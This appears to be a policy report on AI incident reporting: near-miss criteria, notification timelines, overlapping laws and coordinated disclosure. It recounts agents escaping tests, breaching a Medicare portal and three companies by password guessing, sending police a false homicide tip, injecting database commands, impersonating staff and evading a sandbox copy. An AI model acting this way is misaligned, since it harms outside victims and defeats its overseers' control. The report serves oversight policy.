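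Under ICAO's guidance, the test for a serious incident is whether the event could credibly have become an accident and what defences remained. AI developers could borrow this test by counting the controls left between an agent and outsiders. If the agent got past all but one, the near miss would be serious, while a probe that failed at the first control would be minor. Counting controls is more practical than estimating how much harm an escaped agent might have done.

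Counting the remaining controls can overstate how much protection was left, because controls on AI agents may not fail independently. A single configuration error can undo several at once, and an agent that has learned to fool one monitoring model may fool its copies too, so a developer that counts four remaining controls may effectively have had only one.

### Criteria tested on ten incidents

AI has no established incident scale, but *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response and tests them on ten incidents. An assessor first checks whether AI was a cause and whether the event is in scope. Help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over a model all go straight to the top level, even without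 confirmed harm. For other events, the assessor looks for earlier events with the same root cause, then considers severity, spread across borders and whether the damage is reversible. A near miss counts if it reveals a failure that could affect other systems or countries.

Five of the ten incidents were classified as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The escalated incidents included a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used AI, mass production of sexual deepfakes, and psychological harm from chatbots. One alert concerned an exposed database on a platform for AI agents. It met the near-miss criterion because the exposure had done limited harm, at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, but could have reached level 4 or 5 if someone had exploited it. The discarded incidents included an alleged ricin plot that Gomez and colleagues themselves label a near miss. A near-miss criterion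 does not help with events that are discarded before it is applied, for instance because nobody can show that AI contributed.

Gomez and colleagues trace most missed incidents to the design of existing rules. Laws often require a report only after harm is confirmed, and the developer may never see that harm because it happens elsewhere. Public health rules avoid this problem for a few diseases, such as smallpox, by requiring countries to notify the World Health Organization of even a single case. Laws also assess each event separately. At its peak, the Grok chatbot produced about 6,700 sexual deepfakes an hour, but any one of them would score too low to require a report. EU rules already require banks and other financial firms to combine computer failures that share a root cause.

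Combining cases did not fully solve the problem. The criteria normally require an incident to reach level 4 in at least one category of harm on the quantified scale before it can escalate on severity, and neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm did. Gomez and colleagues escalated both after judging each group of cases as a whole, so the result depends a good deal on their judgement. They also chose the incidents and designed the criteria. The exercise is good evidence of gaps in the rules, but ten cases cannot show how often real incidents would fall into them.

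### A duty to report near misses

In its May brief, the Frontier Model Forum says formal reports should be limited to clearly defined incidents. It thinks most near misses belong instead in information sharing, a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments. The Forum argues that a broad legal definition would bury serious cases under trivial ones, and that companies would each interpret a vague one differently. It also warns that companies would share less if joining an exchange exposed them to a duty to report.

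The Forum already runs such an exchange. In March 2025 its members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to share information on weaknesses in models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. The three developers best known for staying out of SAFE therefore have a confidential channel to one another. The Forum reports that the exchange has led to security improvements at member firms.

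Most of the agreement's categories concern what an outsider might do to a model or with it, so a badly configured test network fits them only loosely. The agreement was more than a year old when models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were escaping from tests in the summer of 2026. That does not prove that members kept quiet, but a company can honour the agreement by sharing new jailbreaks, so other members may never learn about the network problem.

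GovAI takes the opposite view and wants the law to cover near misses. The best reason for a mandate is that a company can usually keep a near miss to itself, but under a mandate it would take a legal risk by hiding one that an auditor or whistleblower could later reveal. Bloomberg Government reports that one supporter of a federal database is closer to the Forum's position, and would require reports of deaths, infrastructure disruption and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, but keep near-miss reporting voluntary.

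Aviation law defines one kind of near miss, the "serious incident", lists examples, and requires European airlines to report it. This weakens the Forum's argument for leaving near misses out of the law because they are vague, since lawmakers could write a better definition. But the Forum is right that the available definitions for AI are not ready. A duty to report "significant" uninstructed actions would leave companies and regulators arguing over whether trivial cases count.

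A legislature could begin with a short list of clear-cut near misses, such as an agent reaching the open internet from a test that was supposed to be sealed, or the theft of a model's weights, even if nobody has used them yet. These reports should go to a public body that can warn other developers and does not punish prompt, honest reporting. SAFE or the Forum could collect the less clear cases, where a reviewer from another company may be better able than an official to recognise a familiar mistake.

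### The ratio of 300 to one

The Forum's worry about volume is reasonable, and people often quantify it with a ratio of 300 near misses to every harmful event. The ratio comes from Herbert Heinrich of the Travelers Insurance Company, who estimated in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that out of 330 similar accidents to the same worker, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury.

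Heinrich's figures give 300 near misses for 30 harmful events, or ten for each, because minor injuries are harmful too. The popular version, 300 to one, leaves out the minor injuries. Suppose developers cause 20 harmful incidents in a year, and an engineer needs four hours to assess each near miss. At 300 to one, there would be 6,000 reports, enough work for about 13 full-time engineers. At ten to one, there would be 200, which one engineer could assess in under six months.

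Neither number is very reliable. Heinrich never published the underlying records, and insurers and factories in the 1920s had little reason to record accidents that hurt nobody. In 1969 another insurance researcher, Frank Bird, analysed about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies and estimated that there were 600 near misses for each serious injury, but he based the near-miss figure on interviews. Such ratios vary with the industry and with what people count.

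They also encourage the belief that reducing small events reduces disasters in proportion. The injury record at BP's Texas City refinery was improving before an explosion killed 15 workers there in 2005. Slips and falls have different causes from explosions, so the injury record BP was tracking did not measure the risk of an explosion. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by treating a drop in unwanted purchases as progress on safety while its test networks still leaked.

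For AI agents, the ratio of near misses to escapes depends almost entirely on what counts as a near miss. If 500 undetected escapes occurred over the summer, which is well within the range Johnson's researchers consider possible, a ratio of 300 to one would imply 150,000 near misses. A developer that counted every blocked connection as a near miss could record more than that in an afternoon.

Developers could report the most trivial events in aggregate. Each quarter, a company would tell the exchange how many blocked probes it had logged per thousand hours of testing, and investigate if the rate rose sharply. Gomez and colleagues recommend a similar method for harms that never form a distinct event, such as the signs of possible psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts that roughly 500,000 people a week show while using ChatGPT. Banks monitor fraud this way, and act when losses exceed a set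 tolerance. A rise in blocked probes might mean that a new model probes more often, or that the company has installed a better monitor, so the company would also need to report any change in monitoring.

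## Who must be told, and how soon

A developer can send its count of blocked probes to one recipient each quarter. When an agent breaks into somebody else's computers, several parties need to know within days, and a report to a regulator or an exchange reaches only one of them. A coordination duty covers the others by requiring the developer, in addition to filing the report, to notify the people affected and work with them, other developers and the authorities.

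The first step is to find out whose agent acted, which Hugging Face could not do by itself in July. Whoever ran the agent then has to warn the affected party, which must close the gap, change any stolen passwords and look for files the agent left behind. Other developers need a warning if their agents could get out the same way. Everyone involved has to agree when to publish, because attackers will know where to look if the announcement comes before the repair.

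### Three slow notices

OpenAI's notice to Australia is the best documented, because the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline, in Australian time. An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the Medicare statistics portal early on June 19. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI searched its old training and evaluation runs, and its security team had documented the Medicare breach by August 12. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, at 2:42 a.m. on September 10, using an address for tip-offs from the public.

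Staff found OpenAI's email in a daily sweep almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on September 15 and told the national cybersecurity centre the same day. The news didn't reach the prime minister's office until nine days after OpenAI's email. Anthony Albanese announced the breach on September 24 and called both the delay and the form of the notice unacceptable, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026).

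Google's case began in May, in a hacking exercise run by the security firm Irregular. Gemini had to retrieve information from a fictional company's software, but a real company had the same name and the test had internet access by mistake (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). The model guessed passwords in one intrusion and used credentials from a public repository in two others, stopping each time once it identified the company as real. Irregular told the developers concerned in late July. Google said it had made sure the three companies knew, but its statement in *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives no date. The public found out on September 18 from *The Wall Street Journal*.

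Google had seen no need to tell the public about the intrusions, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026) reports that Google regarded them as "mistaken identity" rather than misalignment. That may describe the model fairly, but a hacked company has to change its passwords whatever the model believed. Anthropic, whose models had escaped from Irregular's tests in the same way, told Irregular and the hacked companies on July 27 and published its account that week, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

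The third notice was Anthropic's own. In July one of its models sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. Anthropic published an account of the episode on October 9.

In the table below, each interval runs from the end of the one before it.

| Case | Time to detect | Time to notify the victim | Time to tell the public |
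|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 54 days (June 19 to August 12) | 29 days (to September 10) | 14 days (to September 24) |
| Gemini | Two to three months (May to late July) | Unknown | Seven to eight weeks after detection (September 18) |
| Philadelphia tip | About two months (July to late September) | One or two weeks (early October) | Days (October 9) |

In Australia and Philadelphia, detection took longer than everything else. Reporting deadlines start only after detection, so Anthropic could have met every deadline and the police would still have waited until late September to be told.

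News of incidents elsewhere seems to have sped up detection more than any deadline has. The Hugging Face incident prompted OpenAI to review its old logs, where it found the Medicare breach, and Irregular warned the other developers within days of Anthropic's notice. So there is a good case for having developers warn one another even when nobody knows whether a second company has the same problem, because the recipient can search its logs to find out.

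### One incident on four timetables

Suppose a large Californian developer belongs to SAFE, has signed the EU's code of practice and sells its model in New York. On Monday, February 1, 2027, it discovers that one of its agents, using a released model for an internal task, got into the network of a hospital in Lyon and altered medication records. The agent did not deceive anyone. On Thursday, February 4, the hospital tells the developer that a patient has received the wrong dose and is seriously ill.

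| Date | Rule | What the developer owes | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1 | SAFE | Immediate warning | The hospital |
| February 5 | SAFE | Confidential first report | SAFE |
| February 5 | California, if the incident puts other patients in imminent danger | Urgent notice | A suitable authority, such as a police or public-safety agency |
| February 6 | EU code, for a serious cybersecurity breach | First report | The AI Office |
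| February 7 | New York | Incident report | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| February 19 | California | Incident report | The Office of Emergency Services |
| February 19 | EU code, for serious harm to health | First report on the injury | The AI Office |
| March 3 | SAFE | Preliminary findings | The public |

A developer can meet all these deadlines by working to the earliest. The laws' timing and scope are a harder problem. On February 1, a warning could still have protected the patient, but neither state's law applies yet, because a loss of control becomes a critical safety incident only once somebody has died or been hurt. California's 24-hour rule also applies only to events that meet that definition. Only SAFE, and none of the three AI laws, requires the developer to warn the hospital.

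California's emergency office has no authority in Lyon, so the developer should presumably send the urgent notice to a French agency, which it would have to identify within a day. The report to the AI Office would be due on February 6, or on February 3 if the developer decided that the agent had seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

The warning also sets a deadline for the hospital. Under the EU's data protection law, the hospital must notify the French data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of a breach of patient data, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The hospital will depend on the developer for most of the facts.

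The sharpest conflict comes on March 3, when SAFE's draft calls for public findings. California keeps its report out of public records, and the AI Office or the French police may still be investigating. The draft avoids a direct clash by letting the developer postpone publication because of legal or investigative constraints. By March 3, the developer will have described the same event to at least four bodies at different stages of its own inquiry, and a plaintiff's lawyer who obtained the reports could present every correction as a contradiction.

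### Avoiding duplicate reports

American cybersecurity law already has a problem with overlapping reporting requirements. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, administered by 22 agencies. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 adds another, but also provides a way to combine them. Organisations in sectors such as energy, finance and health will have to report a substantial incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

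An organisation can skip the report to CISA if it already has to give another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar time. That agency must also have an agreement with CISA and a mechanism for passing reports on to it. The act also bars litigants from obtaining a CIRCIA report or using it as evidence, a protection SAFE's members would like.

CIRCIA would help less with AI incidents than its purpose suggests. It requires the organisation that suffers an attack to report it, so an American hospital would have to report to CISA, while the developer whose agent broke in might not. Its exemption for duplicate reports also covers only reports to federal agencies, whereas the binding AI rules come from states and the EU.

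The act also doesn't bind anyone until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 that would have covered more than 300,000 organisations, and many of them objected to its breadth. CISA missed Congress's October 2025 deadline and moved its target to May 2026. In February 2026 it was still planning public meetings on the rule's scope. It was easy to agree that nobody should file twice, but the dispute over who should file at all delayed the rest.

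A shared form for AI incidents would need California, New York and the AI Office to accept it, each adding any questions its own law requires. The ISO project's list of fields could supply the common part. California can already accept compliance with an equivalent federal document in place of its own report, which is a small start.

### A centre to route the warnings

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by 34 researchers, proposed a central body to route reports of flaws in AI systems. Longpre and Appel summarise the plan in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. An outside researcher who finds a flaw would fill in a standard form giving the system, the time, a description, steps to reproduce the flaw and the policies it violates. For a flaw in a model's outputs, the researcher would add how often it appears. The central body, a Disclosure Coordination Center,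 would then send the report to everyone who might have to act, including data providers and developers.

The proposal is based on the observation that a flaw in one general-purpose system often exists in similar ones. Researchers now tend to tell one developer or nobody, partly because they fear legal action. Longpre and Appel therefore want developers to promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules. They also want developers to set up proper reporting channels, since many offer only an email address.

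The centre would mainly serve outsiders who find flaws in a company's model, but a company could also use it to report what its own agent had done. In the case of OpenAI's email to Australia, a centre with a telephone number for each national cybersecurity agency could have reached the right people on September 10 instead of five days later, though it would not have shortened the 29 days before OpenAI wrote.

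The centre would also hold many companies' reports of unrepaired flaws, so it should pass them on quickly and keep only what it needs to track the repairs.

### What the warning should contain

OpenAI's email reported a "security vulnerability", and Services Australia treated it as one. Staff spent the first working days checking whether the flaw was real, which is the normal response to such a report. But somebody had already used the flaw, and the agency also needed to find out what the agent had done.

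*When it comes to AI incidents*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, explains why one reporting process does not suit both security and safety incidents. A security report has to help people judge how easily an attacker could repeat the event. Publicizing a weakness widely does little extra harm if attackers already know about it, but if few people know, it may be better to keep the weakness secret until somebody has fixed it. Most safety reports, such as one about a traffic camera that read the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, need none of this. The post proposes either adding security fields to the OECD's form or running a parallel process that remains compatible with it. Because a safety incident may reveal a vulnerability, the post also recommends a clear path for escalating one kind of report to the other.

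The post defines security incidents as intentional acts by an attacker. An escaped agent doesn't fit that definition well, because it exploited a real flaw although nobody meant any harm. For the Medicare portal, two linked reports would have worked better than one. The first would have described the flaw in confidence to the agency's engineers. The second would have notified the government that an outside agent had run commands on its server, and could have been sent before the engineers confirmed anything.

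Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts to list the data that a report on an agent compromised by an attacker should include. They note that the same description could also serve for incidents an agent causes. They want investigators to have the agent's messages and reasoning, everything it read or wrote, and every tool it used, with the arguments it passed and the responses it got. They also distinguish what the design allowed from what happened. For example, an agent may have used only two of the twenty tools it had permission to use, or a person who was supposed to approve each step may have approved none.

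Different recipients need different parts of this record. To find out whose agent acted, an investigator needs the identity the agent used for each tool call and the chain of delegation, meaning the person or agent who set the task and anyone who passed it on. The victim mostly needs the times, the files and the method of entry. Other developers need to know how the agent got out. Sending everyone the full record would be dangerous because it can include personal data and authentication tokens, the digital keys that let an agent into a system. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the evidence a company should keep from the part it should disclose, but they leave open what that part should include.

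They also point out that the EU's logging rules require companies to keep certain logs for at least six months but don't specify fields for tool calls or delegation. Six months would have comfortably covered the Medicare breach, but it might not cover an attack that someone prepares slowly by planting instructions in an agent's memory.

### Outside tests

Irregular was involved in incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards. When two companies run a test together, each can assume the other is watching the agent or will call the victim.

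Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, proposed minimum standards for evaluators after agents that the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs was testing attacked its website. According to *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026), Trajectory gave the agents an impossible task in October and told them never to give up. The agents looked for benchmark answers on Epoch's live site, tried to inject commands into its database and impersonated its staff. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy, but they worked out that it was a copy and twice went back to the real site.

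Epoch wants evaluators to get informed consent before a test, actively monitor the agents during it and report fully afterwards. Monitoring would have helped most in Irregular's tests. A consent requirement would have done less for the companies Gemini broke into, because nobody meant to involve them. It could still help if it made evaluators check whether a fictional target shares its name with a real company.

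Trajectory and Epoch published their accounts on the same day, though no law required either to do so. Neely thinks each stayed honest because it knew the other would publish. That is plausible, because both organisations knew about the incident and had their own records. The same pressure would not have worked in the Medicare portal case, where the victim had noticed nothing and had no account to publish.

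### The costs of early notice

An early notice will sometimes be wrong, but OpenAI's notice to Australia was inaccurate even though the company had waited a month to send it. In its September 10 email, OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to credentials. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports a later statement in which the company listed credentials among the things its model retrieved. In the same statement, OpenAI named three other Australian bodies whose websites its agents had used, though the agents appear to have taken only public data from one of them.

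A short notice on the first day would have served the agency better. It could have given the time of the intrusion and the method of entry, marked everything else as unconfirmed, and advised the agency to change its passwords as a precaution. But false alarms create work for the recipient. Services Australia's analysts worked overnight to validate the report, and an agency that got such emails every week would soon stop checking them overnight. If senders rated their confidence on a common scale, recipients could decide which reports need an immediate response.

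Publishing before a repair is riskier, because the sender cannot take the information back. Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready, and agreeing on a date with the company might have spared them that worry. Software vendors and researchers already agree on dates through coordinated disclosure, but an agent incident involves publishing both the event and the flaw. The company can tell the public that its agent entered a government portal, then explain the flaw after the repair. The need to keep a flaw secret is therefore a poor reason to wait weeks before announcing the event.

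Police inquiries complicate the timing further. Albanese asked for urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the federal police. A company facing that prospect may, on legal advice, stop talking to its victim, and the police may want it to delay publication. American securities rules offer a sensible model. Since 2023 most listed companies have had four business days to disclose a cyberattack after judging it material, and the Attorney General can postpone this, at first for up to 30 days, if disclosure would endanger national security or public safety. A public official therefore decides on the delay, which is temporary, whereas SAFE's draft lets the company itself decide that an investigation prevents it from publishing.

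Small developers would find all this harder. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and few companies have the staff for that or a lawyer who knows which agency to call in Lyon. Trajectory's oversight lapsed when a manager went on medical leave. Yet the company wrote up its failures in detail, which suggests that a small firm can produce a thorough report if it has time. It makes sense to ask small developers to warn victims immediately, like everyone else, since that takes an email and a telephone call, but to give them longer for the analysis.

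### What a compact can settle

SAFE's members could settle much of this among themselves. They could each publish a contact that is staffed at night, agree on a one-page first notice, and promise to search their old logs when another member reports a new way for a model to escape a test. Their contracts with evaluators could incorporate Epoch's standards and specify who calls the victim. They could also set a default publication date, so any company that wanted more time would have to ask for it.

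Other parts need a law because they depend on people outside the compact. A cloud provider may refuse to name the customer behind an attacking agent unless it receives a legal order. Only the authorities can agree to accept one another's reports, and only a legislature can stop a plaintiff from using a hurried first notice as an admission.

The duty to warn the victim is the strongest candidate for legislation, because the victim may have no other way of learning what happened. Legislators could model it on the laws in every American state that require companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked. A similar clause could cover any organisation whose systems an agent has entered without permission. It would have to apply even when no one was harmed, and to internal tests as well as released products, or it would miss most of the intrusions of 2026.
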